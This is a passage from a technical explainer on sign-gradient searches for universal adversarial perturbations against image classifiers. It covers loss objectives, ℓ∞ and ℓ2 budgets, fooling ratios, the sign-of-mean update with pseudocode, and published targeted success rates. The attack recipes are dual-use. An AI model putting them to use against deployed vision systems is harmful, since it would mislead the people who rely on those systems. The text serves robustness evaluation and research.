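# Sign-gradient search for universal adversarial perturbations: update rules, step sizes and clipping

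## What is a universal perturbation, and what does a search for one optimise?

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single pattern of small changes that alters a classifier's answer on a large share of inputs when added to each of them. The best-known examples are for images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports a pattern for each of six neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Each pattern changed the predicted label of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 validation images, depending on the network, without moving any pixel value by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers have since found such patterns for text and speech, according to the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020). Much of the later work searches for the pattern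 by following the gradient of a loss averaged over many inputs, often using only the gradient's sign.

### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

A classifier is a function f with adjustable parameters θ, here the weights of a neural network. It takes an input x, such as an image's pixel values, and returns a probability for each class. To do this, the network first computes a raw score for every class. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their total, giving positive probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

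The usual measure of how badly the classifier does on an input x with label y is the cross-entropy loss,

L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y(x),

where p_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class y. A probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.2 a loss of 1.6, and a probability of 0.001 a loss of 6.9. The loss approaches zero as the classifier becomes confident in y and has no upper limit.

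Training lowers this loss by changing the weights θ. The gradient of L with respect to θ has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight grows, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against this gradient. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes it, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, while the weights stay fixed. That gradient has one entry per pixel value, and a positive entry means that slightly increasing the value would raise the loss. An attack on a classifier therefore reverses training by changing the input to raise the loss. Mądry and Kolter make nearly the same comparison in their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, where they write that gradient descent finds good parameters and the same method finds a bad perturbation.

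### One input or nearly all of them

Most adversarial attacks compute a change for a single input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an adversarial example as an input with a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes the model give a confident wrong answer. To alter the label of another input, an attacker has to run the calculation again, which requires access to the model.

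A perturbation δ is universal if k(x + δ) ≠ k(x) for most x from the distribution of inputs, where k(x) is the predicted label of x. δ is computed beforehand, and applying it to an input takes one addition. The attacker doesn't need to see the input, which suits some physical attacks. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, give the example of a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens, which in effect adds the same pattern to every frame.

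A universal perturbation generally has to be larger than one made for a single image, because it is fixed in advance and cannot be adapted to what is in the picture. When Mummadi and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on street scenes, the perturbation made for one image both weakened real edges and added structure from a false scene, whereas the universal one could only add structure. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, note that universal perturbations on ImageNet typically had a maximum pixel change of 10, while a change of 2 is often enough to degrade an ordinary classifier badly if the attacker tailors it to each image.

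A universal perturbation changes many more labels than random noise of the same length. On CaffeNet, one of the six networks in the original experiments, a universal perturbation changed 85% of the labels, while random vectors changed 10%.

### The two objectives

An untargeted search wants any wrong answer. Given n inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it looks for the δ that solves

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

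The constraint keeps the norm of δ within the perturbation budget ε. The label yᵢ can be either the true class or the class that the classifier predicts for the clean input. Shafahi and colleagues use the ordinary training loss, which takes the true class, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, use the model's own prediction. The choice matters for clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. With true labels, the search pushes these inputs further from the correct class, even though they are already misclassified. Using predicted labels pushes them away from their current wrong class instead, and requires no human annotation.

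A targeted search picks a class t in advance and wants every input to land there:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The targeted objective does not use the true labels. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) defines the targeted loss as the logarithm of the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and a vector with a one at t and zeros elsewhere. That cross-entropy is −log p_t, as above. Mummadi and colleagues note that switching from the untargeted to the targeted objective in code only requires replacing y with the target and reversing the sign of the step.

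The two problems still behave differently. The targeted loss cannot fall below zero, so an input that the model already classifies as t with high confidence contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The untargeted loss has no upper limit, so a few inputs with very large losses can raise the mean while most predicted labels stay the same. Some searches therefore cap each input's loss.

The attacker ultimately cares about how many labels change, but neither objective measures this directly. That number jumps when an input crosses a decision boundary (the surface where two classes tie for the highest score) and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient. The mean loss is a smooth substitute for it.

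### Budgets, and where 10/255 comes from

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest absolute entry, so an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel value separately and lets all of them reach the limit at once. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, so an ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes and allows a large change in one place if the rest are small.

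For their ImageNet experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a budget of 10 in the ℓ∞ norm and 2,000 in the ℓ2 norm to keep the perturbations much smaller than the images. The average validation image has an ℓ∞ norm of about 250 and an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000, so each budget is about 4% of the image's norm. They called the perturbations "quasi-imperceptible" and supported this with sample pictures, but did not test it on viewers.

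A result under one norm cannot replace a result under the other, because the two budgets allow different amounts of change even though both are 4%. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value changes by 10, the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 3,880, nearly double the ℓ2 budget.

When software stores pixel values between 0 and 1, the ℓ∞ budget of 10 becomes 10/255, or about 0.039. In an image with 8 bits per value, that is ten of the smallest steps the format can record. In *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), Zhang, Benz and colleagues call this budget a popular choice and trace it to the original experiments. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used 10/255 for every method in their 2025 comparison, and *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) includes results at 8, 10 and 16. Nothing about human or network vision makes 10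 special, and researchers probably keep using it so that they can compare new methods with older ones.

Work with other norms or goals often uses different budgets. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) sets ℓ2 budgets of 3,000 and 4,000 for its ImageNet attacks, equal to 6% and 8% of the mean image norm.

### Counting successes

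The fooling ratio is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when δ is added. Accuracy under perturbation is the share that the classifier labels correctly with δ added. The two need not sum to one if the classifier makes mistakes on clean inputs.

Suppose a classifier labels 75 of 100 images correctly, and a perturbation makes 60 of those 75 labels wrong and leaves the other 15 unchanged. The two measures then depend on what happens to the 25 images that the classifier had already mislabelled.

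| The 25 images that were wrong to begin with | Fooling ratio | Accuracy under perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| keep their wrong labels | 60% | 15% |
| move to other wrong labels | 85% | 15% |
| move to the correct labels | 85% | 40% |

The first two rows are plausible in practice, but the last is unlikely. The VGG-16 network that Hirano and Takemoto attacked has a clean accuracy of 71.6% on ImageNet, so about 28% of the images fall in this ambiguous group. Shafahi and colleagues report accuracy under perturbation, while most papers that compare attacks on ImageNet report fooling ratios, so readers need more information to convert one figure into the other.

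For targeted attacks, the measure is the targeted success rate, the share of inputs that the classifier puts in class t once δ is added. This includes inputs that were already in class t. These inputs hardly affect the rate on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten equally large classes, the rate would be about 10% for an accurate classifier even with no perturbation.

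Untargeted perturbations often look targeted, even though nobody chose a target class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that theirs made networks assign most images to a handful of "dominant labels", and Mummadi and colleagues found that an undefended network assigned nearly every perturbed image to the same wrong class.

All of these measures are most informative on inputs not used in the search. The original experiments used 10,000 training images to compute each perturbation and the 50,000 validation images to test it. The fooling ratio was only slightly lower on the validation images. For GoogLeNet, it was 80.8% on the images used in the search and 78.9% on the validation images.

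### How much harm can a single pattern do?

Mummadi and colleagues define three risks, each an expected loss over the data distribution, to place the universal problem between two others. The set of allowed perturbations, S, contains the zero perturbation.

- Expected risk: E[L(θ, x, y)], the mean loss on clean inputs.
- Universal adversarial risk: the supremum over δ in S of E[L(θ, x + δ, y)], the highest mean loss that a single δ can cause.
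- Adversarial risk: E[the supremum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)], the mean loss when every input gets its own worst perturbation.

For any classifier,

expected risk ≤ universal adversarial risk ≤ adversarial risk.

The first inequality holds because setting δ = 0 in the universal risk gives the expected risk, and the supremum over S is at least the value at δ = 0. For the second, the loss on each input under any fixed δ in S is at most the loss under that input's own worst perturbation, which is also chosen from S. Averaging over inputs preserves this inequality, and since it holds for every δ in S, it also holds for the supremum.

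The size of the gaps depends on whether the same perturbation raises the loss on many inputs. For example, suppose two inputs have one feature each, the perturbation budget is 1, and the losses under a perturbation δ are 1 + δ and 1 − δ. The mean loss is 1 for every δ, so the universal risk equals the expected risk. With a separate perturbation for each input, both losses reach 2. Real classifiers evidently differ from this example, because universal perturbations work on them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this success to correlations between different parts of the decision boundary, meaning that the directions that lead out of the correct region are similar for many images.

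A classifier that withstands per-input attacks at some budget also withstands universal attacks at that budget, but the converse does not hold.

### What the searcher knows, and why evaluators search

Gradient-based searches assume white-box access. In the threat model of Mummadi and colleagues, the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can obtain the loss and its gradient for any input. The attacker does not know the inputs on which the perturbation will be used, but has other inputs from the same distribution. Someone testing their own model already has white-box access. The assumption is strong for an outside attacker, though a perturbation found on one network often also works on others. The perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the five other networks they tested.

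Such a tester needs a good search because nobody can compute the universal risk of a deep network exactly. The risk is at least as high as the loss caused by any δ the search finds, but a failed search is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Mummadi and colleagues therefore report robustness as an upper bound. For an undefended network on 200 ImageNet classes, they found a universal perturbation with a maximum change of 8.4 that raised the misclassification rate to 75%, and a better search could only lower the 8.4.

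A weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had shown this for attacks on single inputs. Its method found perturbations about five times smaller on average than those from the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a one-step attack, so an evaluator using only the one-step attack would have greatly overestimated the same classifiers' robustness.

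### The original search

DeepFool is also the core step of the first search for universal perturbations. For a linear classifier with two classes and score w·x + b, the smallest change to x in the ℓ2 norm that reaches the boundary is −(w·x + b)w/‖w‖². DeepFool treats a network as linear around the current point, estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. It is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but in practice it finds very small ones.

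The universal version wraps a loop around it:

1. Start from δ = 0.
2. Take the next image xᵢ. If δ already changes its label, skip it.
3. Otherwise run DeepFool from xᵢ + δ to get a small extra change Δᵢ that alters the label.
4. Add Δᵢ to δ and project the sum back onto the budget, that is, replace it by the nearest allowed perturbation.
5. After each pass through the images, measure the fooling ratio on them. Stop if it has reached the desired level, and otherwise make another pass.

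This approach produced the fooling ratios of 78% to 94% above, and it does not need much data. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed GoogLeNet's predicted label on more than 30% of validation images.

But each Δᵢ is computed for a single image, so it may undo what an earlier one achieved, and the projection may undo Δᵢ itself. The fooling ratio therefore need not rise from one pass to the next, and Shafahi and colleagues point out that the outer loop is not guaranteed to converge. When it does stop, it has found one of many perturbations that meet the two conditions, not necessarily the best, as Chaubey and colleagues observe. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images and obtained five nearly perpendicular perturbations for the same network, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. The loop is also slow, since it handles images one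 at a time and may run an iterative attack on each.

DeepFool also has no targeted form, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). It moves an input toward whichever decision boundary is nearest. To push inputs toward a chosen class, Hirano and Takemoto kept the loop and replaced DeepFool with a targeted version of the Fast Gradient Sign Method.

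## How does the update follow from the Fast Gradient Sign Method?

Hirano and Takemoto's loop still attacks one image at a time and adds up the results. A search can avoid these separate attacks by averaging the gradient over many images and taking the sign of the average. This update solves the same maximisation problem as the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), but uses the gradient of the mean loss instead of the gradient for one input.

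### The best step for one input

Let g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) be the input gradient. For a small change η, calculus gives the linear approximation

L(θ, x + η, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·η.

Goodfellow and colleagues linearised the loss in this way and took the η that raises it most within an ℓ∞ budget. The first term does not depend on η, which leaves the problem

maximise g·η = Σⱼ gⱼηⱼ subject to |ηⱼ| ≤ ε for every coordinate j.

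Each ηⱼ appears in only one term of the sum and has its own limit, so the coordinates do not compete with each other. The largest possible value of gⱼηⱼ is ε|gⱼ|. A positive gⱼ calls for ηⱼ = ε and a negative one for ηⱼ = −ε. If gⱼ is zero, the choice makes no difference, and the usual convention sign(0) = 0 leaves that coordinate unchanged. The solution is therefore

η = ε·sign(g), with a predicted gain in loss of ε Σⱼ |gⱼ| = ε‖g‖₁.

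The symbol ‖g‖₁ stands for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries.

The update uses the sign of the gradient g because the perturbation is constrained to an ℓ∞ ball. This ball is a cube, and a linear function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner, where every coordinate is at its limit. Under an ℓ2 constraint, the best step is εg/‖g‖₂, which keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

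The gain can be large even when ε is tiny, because it adds up over all coordinates. If g has n entries with an average magnitude of m, the gain is εmn. If the perturbation is instead random noise of the same size, with each ηⱼ independently +ε or −ε with equal probability, the expected gain is zero and its standard deviation is ε‖g‖₂. The FGSM gain is up to √n times this standard deviation, or up to about 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

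### How far the linear approximation holds

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the exact optimum. The loss depends on x only through the score w·x + b and always rises as the score moves toward the wrong class, so the step that moves the score furthest that way raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An FGSM step of ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

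Neural networks are not linear, so for them the step is only a good guess. At the same ε, it gave an error rate of 89.4% on a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly by counting the linear pieces of a network between an image and its FGSM version. It found many, and FGSM directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. A high count rules out a single linear function over the whole step, but it doesn't show how much the slope changes from piece to piece.

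In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with budgets ε from 2 to 128. The smallest budgets halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 network, and accuracy stayed about the same up to ε = 32. The linear approximation predicts a gain in loss 16 times as large at ε = 32 as at ε = 2. Accuracy and loss are different measures, but a plateau this long suggests that the gradient at x doesn't reliably predict how the network behaves far from x. The usual remedy is to take short steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

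### One pattern for many inputs

Let F(δ) be the mean loss that an untargeted universal search raises. Since δ is simply added to each input, the derivative of each input's loss with respect to δ equals the input gradient at xᵢ + δ. Call that gradient gᵢ. The gradient of F is then the mean ḡ = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ, and the maximisation above applies with ḡ in place of g. Starting from δ = 0, the best first-order pattern is

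δ = ε·sign(ḡ), with a predicted gain in mean loss of ε‖ḡ‖₁.

If every input could have its own FGSM step instead, the mean gain would be ε times the average of ‖gᵢ‖₁. The absolute value of an average is never more than the average of the absolute values. Applying this to each coordinate and adding up gives

ε‖E g‖₁ ≤ ε·E‖g‖₁,

where E denotes the average over inputs. This is the first-order counterpart of the earlier result that universal risk cannot exceed adversarial risk.

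The difference between the two sides is the first-order cost of using a single pattern, and it has a simple form. In coordinate j, let Pⱼ be the average of the positive gradient entries, counting the negative ones as zero, and let Nⱼ be the average size of the negative entries, counting the positive ones as zero. The average absolute value is Pⱼ + Nⱼ, while the absolute average is |Pⱼ − Nⱼ|. The cost is therefore

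2ε Σⱼ min(Pⱼ, Nⱼ).

It is zero only if no coordinate has gradients of opposite sign. The two inputs of the earlier example, with losses 1 + δ and 1 − δ, are at the other extreme. Their gradients are 1 and −1, so the mean is zero and a shared pattern loses the entire gain. Mummadi and colleagues describe this conflict as a competition in which data points "pull" the perturbation in different directions.

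### The iterated rule

The full search repeats this step with a small step size α and returns to the budget each time. For a target class t, the rule is

δ ← clip(δ − α·sign((1/m) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(θ, xᵢ + δ, t)), −ε, ε),

where the sum covers a batch of m inputs. In pseudocode:

```
1  δ ← 0
2  repeat K times:
3      draw a batch of inputs x₁, …, xₘ
4      g ← (1/m) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(θ, xᵢ + δ, t)
5      δ ← δ − α · sign(g)
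6      δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)
7  return δ
```

Line 1 starts from no perturbation. Mummadi and colleagues instead start from a random point within the budget.

Line 3 replaces the full set of inputs with a sample, so the sign can be wrong where the true mean is close to zero.

Line 4 adds the current δ to every input in the batch, runs the network, computes the loss as if t were the correct label, and backpropagates to the input. This gives the gradient at xᵢ + δ, not at the clean input, so each iteration makes a new linear approximation around the current pattern. The gradients have to be averaged before the sign is taken, as the example below shows.

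Line 5 moves every coordinate with a non-zero mean gradient by exactly α, so entries of 0.5 and 0.0005 in g produce the same movement. Multiplying g by any positive number doesn't change the update either, so a programmer can sum the gradients instead of averaging them. Without the sign, the choice between summing and averaging would matter. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Solve for a Universal Perturbation*, a software tutorial whose search uses an ℓ2 budget and no sign, tells users to average the loss because a sum would scale the gradient with the batch size.

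Line 6 sets any coordinate above ε to ε and any below −ε to −ε, which gives the nearest point of the ℓ∞ ball. Many implementations also clip xᵢ + δ to the valid pixel range.

To first order, one iteration lowers the batch's mean loss by α‖g‖₁, minus any reduction lost to clipping. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass per input, and a graphics processor can handle the whole batch in parallel. Shafahi and colleagues, who search with batch gradients, report finding a perturbation 13 times faster than with the original DeepFool loop.

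### Why the targeted step has a minus sign

The untargeted rule climbs the loss on each input's own label:

δ ← clip(δ + α·sign((1/m) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)), −ε, ε).

The targeted rule has a minus sign because it descends the loss on the target class t. Kurakin and colleagues explain this sign for attacks on single inputs. The attacker wants to raise log p_t, the log-probability of the target, and so moves along its gradient. The cross-entropy loss on t is −log p_t, so this means moving against the gradient of the loss.

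The label and the sign have to change together. A search with label t and a plus sign would push inputs away from the target, while one with label yᵢ and a minus sign would make the classifier more confident in the labels the attack is meant to change.

The two rules also weight the inputs differently. Write z_k for the raw score of class k. Differentiating the softmax gives the direction in which a single input pulls a targeted search:

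−∇ₓL(θ, x, t) = Σ p_k(∇ₓz_t − ∇ₓz_k), summed over all classes k other than t.

This direction raises the target's score relative to each rival, with more weight on rivals that have a higher probability. The weights add up to 1 − p_t, so inputs the model already confidently assigns to t contribute almost nothing. In the untargeted rule, the weights add up to 1 − p_y, which approaches one as an input becomes more badly misclassified. Without a loss cap, the search therefore keeps giving the most weight to inputs that are already misclassified.

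### An example with three inputs

Suppose that three inputs with three features each have these gradients of the loss toward t:

- g₁ = (0.9, −0.2, 0.1)
- g₂ = (−0.1, −0.3, 0.2)
- g₃ = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.3)

Their mean is (0.6, −0.4, 0.6)/3 = (0.200, −0.133, 0.200), and the sign of the mean is (1, −1, 1). With α = 0.01, the targeted step is (−0.01, 0.01, −0.01). If δ started at zero and ε is 0.04, clipping changes nothing. The predicted drop in mean loss is α times the ℓ1 norm of the mean, or 0.01 × 0.533 = 0.0053.

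A majority vote would take the sign of each gradient first and then choose the more common sign in each coordinate. In the first coordinate the signs are +, − and −, so the vote is negative, but the mean is positive because the entry of 0.9 outweighs the two small negative entries. Both methods give the same sign in each of the other two coordinates. The table compares the predicted drops in loss, in multiples of α, where a negative number means that the loss rises.

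| Step | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the mean: (−α, α, −α) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.533 |
| Majority vote: (α, α, −α) | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.133 |
| A separate FGSM step for each input | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.800 |

The sign of the mean lowers the mean loss four times as much as the vote does. By the derivation above, no other step that moves each coordinate by at most α can lower it more, to first order. But the attacker wants as many inputs as possible to be classified as t, and by that standard it is less clear which method is better. Each method lowers the loss of two inputs. The vote lowers the loss of the third input, which the sign of the mean leaves unchanged, but does worse on the first.

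The last row shows how much less a shared pattern achieves than separate steps. Separate steps would lower the mean loss by 0.8α, and the shared pattern lowers it by 0.267α less, a shortfall of one third. Three quarters of this shortfall comes from the first coordinate, where the gradients conflict most. The third coordinate adds nothing to it because all three gradients have the same sign there.

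### From one step to batches

FGSM takes a single step of size ε. Kurakin and colleagues extended it to the basic iterative method, also called iterative FGSM or I-FGSM, which repeats the sign step and clips the image after each one. Each step changes every pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale. They chose enough steps for a pixel to change by the full ε, which meant ten steps for ε = 8.

The same paper introduced a targeted version, which aims at the class that the network considers least likely for the clean image. This was meant to produce more interesting mistakes, since an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only turn one breed of sled dog into another, while the least likely class for a dog might be an aeroplane. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that this iterated, targeted attack can produce images that the network misclassifies more than 99% of the time.

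Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, then extended the iterative method from one image to many. Segmentation networks assign a class, such as pedestrian, to every pixel. The researchers aimed either to make the network output the same fixed segmentation for every image or to remove all pedestrians from its output and leave the rest unchanged. Their update is the targeted rule above, with the same minus sign and clipping, but it averages the gradient over the entire training set at each step. They expected a perturbation with as many free values as the image to overfit, so they optimised a small tile and repeated it across the image.

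Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the iterated attack on single inputs its current name, describing repeated FGSM as "essentially projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative loss function". Ordinary projected gradient descent steps along the gradient itself, but their formula uses the gradient's sign, and the name PGD has referred to the signed version ever since.

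They also ran the attack from many random starting points within the budget. For five example images, they used 100,000 starts each, and the final losses were similar even though the perturbations were far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. But the experiments behind the conjecture perturb one input at a time, so they do not show that a universal search is equally insensitive to its starting point.

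The last change was to sample a new batch at each step, which Mummadi and colleagues and Shafahi and colleagues both did in 2018. Mummadi and colleagues note that a perturbation typically needs many inputs to work on unseen data, and evaluating the mean loss on a random subset keeps the computation at each step manageable.

### One update under several names

Papers use at least four names for the sign-of-mean update, and one of those names also refers to a different algorithm.

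- **uFGSM** comes from Shafahi and colleagues. They use it for a classifier trained against a universal perturbation that follows their "FGSM" rule, and they call the version without the sign uSGD.
- **S-PGD**, short for stochastic PGD, is the name that Mummadi and colleagues use. Deng and Karam (2020), in *A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition*, write it sPGD and trace it to the iterative gradient sign method.
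- **SPGD** is the spelling in Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, who credit the method to Shafahi and colleagues.
- **SGD** or **SGD-UAP** is the name in Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, and in Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*. Both papers describe it as PGD over batches instead of single images.

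The printed rules look less alike than these descriptions suggest.

| Source | Name of the rule | Update as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | FGSM | δ ← δ + ε·sign(E_{x∈B}[∇_δ l(w, x + δ)]) |
| Shafahi and colleagues | SGD | δ ← δ + τ_δ·E_{x∈B}[∇_δ l(w, x + δ)] |
| Mummadi and colleagues | PGD | ξ^(k+1) = Π_S[ξ^(k) + α_k·sgn(∇ₓL_adv(θ, x + ξ^(k), y))] |
| Liu and colleagues | SPGD | δ_{k+1} = δ_k + α·sign(g̃_k), with g̃_k the batch mean |
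| Co and colleagues | SGD | updates "in the direction of" −Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ + δ) |

In these formulas, B is the batch, w the weights, ξ the perturbation, Π_S the projection onto the allowed set, and τ_δ an ordinary learning rate. Mummadi and colleagues give the rule for a single input. They make it universal by replacing L_adv with the mean loss over a set of inputs, and stochastic by drawing a new subset at each iteration.

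Shafahi and colleagues' FGSM rule uses the full budget ε as its step size, so if a pattern starts at zero, each of its values after clipping is −ε, 0 or ε. Mummadi and colleagues let the step size α_k change between iterations and include the projection in the update formula. Shafahi and colleagues write the projection on a separate line and allow any ℓp ball, although the derivation from FGSM supports the sign step only for the ℓ∞ ball.

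Co and colleagues' rule is the hardest to interpret because it has a minus sign but no sign function or step size. Matachana and colleagues print the same direction and state that the algorithm maximises the loss. A step along −Σᵢ ∇L lowers L, so the minus sign fits the targeted attack, but it fits the untargeted attack only if L is the negative of the training loss. The minus sign is probably left over from the usual way of writing gradient descent.

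The missing sign function is probably also a matter of notation. In the documentation for his code, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations on PyTorch*, Co writes that SGD is "also known as" the stochastic PGD of Mummadi and colleagues and of Deng and Karam. Mummadi and colleagues' rule contains the sign function, so if the two are the same algorithm, SGD-UAP also takes a sign step.

Other papers use the name "SGD" literally. The "SGD UAP" algorithm in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) is gradient descent with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. It averages the gradient over a batch and over random transformations of the perturbation, then projects the updated perturbation back within the budget. It does not take the gradient's sign.

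The same step size moves a pixel value by different amounts in sign-gradient and plain gradient updates, so anyone reproducing a result has to check the code or the formula as well as the algorithm's name. Suppose a pixel value has a mean gradient of 0.001 and the step size is 1/255. A sign step moves the value by 1/255, and ten such steps reach a budget of 10/255. A plain gradient step moves it by 1/255,000, and at that rate it would need 10,000 steps to reach the same limit.

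## How well does the search reach a chosen target class?

Hirano and Takemoto report detailed success rates for targeted attacks on ordinary photographs. Their loop, which attacks one image at a time, differs from the sign-of-mean update in several ways that affect how to interpret those rates.

### One image at a time, with an acceptance test

The loop of Hirano and Takemoto keeps the outline of the original DeepFool search but handles each image x differently:

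1. If the classifier already assigns x + δ to the target class t, skip x.
2. Otherwise compute one step ψ that lowers the loss on t at x + δ.
3. Classify x + δ + ψ. If the answer is not t, discard ψ.
4. If the answer is t, project δ + ψ onto the budget and use the result as the new δ.

The loop goes through the images in random order. It stops when all of them are classified as the target class t at the end of a pass, or after a fixed number of passes.

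Under an ℓ∞ budget, ψ is the targeted FGSM step of size α, and under an ℓ2 budget it is the normalised gradient step of length α. All the published runs used ℓ2 budgets, so they took the normalised gradient step. Their results show how well a targeted pattern can reach its chosen class, but they are not evidence about sign steps.

Because of the acceptance test in step 3, an image that needs several steps to reach t contributes nothing to the pattern until steps accepted for other images have brought it within one step of the boundary. The batch rule, by contrast, gives the most weight to images far from the target. If α is so small that no image outside t starts within one step of the boundary, the test accepts no steps and δ stays at zero.

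The test checks only the current image and runs before the projection, so a step can still undo earlier progress, as in the original search. The batch rule has no such test, but it averages the gradients before each step, which rules out steps that would help one image slightly and harm many others.

The result also depends on the order of the images. Take a pattern with two entries, a step length of 1 and a large budget. Suppose image A lands in t once δ₁ reaches 1, and image B does once 0.6δ₁ + 0.8δ₂ reaches 1.5. If A comes first, its step gives δ = (1, 0) and passes the test. B's sum is then 0.6, B's step raises it to 1.6, and both images end in t. If B comes first, its step raises the sum only to 1, so the loop discards the step. A's step then passes, but B stays outside t until the next pass over the data.

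### Success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, Hirano and Takemoto searched on 10,000 training images, 1,000 from each class, with α = 0.006 and at most ten passes. They made a pattern for each of the ten classes on two networks, VGG-20 and ResNet-20. When the pattern's ℓ2 norm was 5% of the mean image norm, the networks classified more than 80% of the images as the target class. Above 10%, they classified nearly all of the images that way.

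The ImageNet search used 40,000 of the validation images, with α = 0.5 and at most five passes. The other 10,000 were held out for testing. The three target classes came from an earlier study, where they were picked at random. The table gives targeted success on the test images at budgets of 6% and 8% of the mean image norm.

| Target class | VGG-16, 6% | VGG-16, 8% | VGG-19, 6% | VGG-19, 8% | ResNet-50, 6% | ResNet-50, 8% |
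|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 57.6% | 80.6% | 55.2% | 80.1% | 66.5% | 89.8% |
| Broccoli | 29.0% | 59.5% | 30.5% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 73.9% |
| Stone wall | 46.7% | 74.5% | 48.1% | 72.9% | 74.4% | 91.3% |

Random patterns of the same length put fewer than 1% of images in the target class. Success on the images used in the search was at most 1.2 percentage points higher than on the test images, so overfitting does not explain the failures. The budget matters much more than overfitting, since raising it by a third increased success by 16.9 to 30.5 points.

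The rates are lower than on CIFAR-10 even though the relative budget is larger. Hirano and Takemoto attribute this mainly to the number of classes, since the target class has to score higher than 999 other classes instead of nine.

The step lengths and the budgets are not all in the same units, so they can't all be compared directly. The mean image norms are 7,381 for CIFAR-10 and 50,135 for ImageNet. Dividing each by the square root of the number of values in an image gives a typical pixel value of about 130, so the norms and budgets use the 0–255 scale. The journal article gives no unit for α. On CIFAR-10 there are at most 100,000 steps of 0.006, which add up to a length of 600 if the loop accepts every step and they all point the same way. That is less than 738, the length of a pattern at 10% of the mean norm. The CIFAR-10 step must therefore be on another scale, probably that of the rescaled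 images the network takes as input. The ImageNet numbers contain no such contradiction, but the step and budget may still be in different units there.

The larger ImageNet budget, an ℓ2 norm of 4,000, allows a root-mean-square change of about 10.3 per pixel value. A pattern that changes every pixel value by 10, the most that the common ℓ∞ budget allows, has nearly the same ℓ2 norm.

### A whole street scene as the target

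Mummadi and colleagues used the signed batch update for a targeted attack on a harder task. They attacked FCN-8, a segmentation network, on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. Their target was the segmentation of one scene, which Metzen and colleagues had also used. The images were 1,024 by 512 pixels, so a single pattern had to control 524,288 labels in each image.

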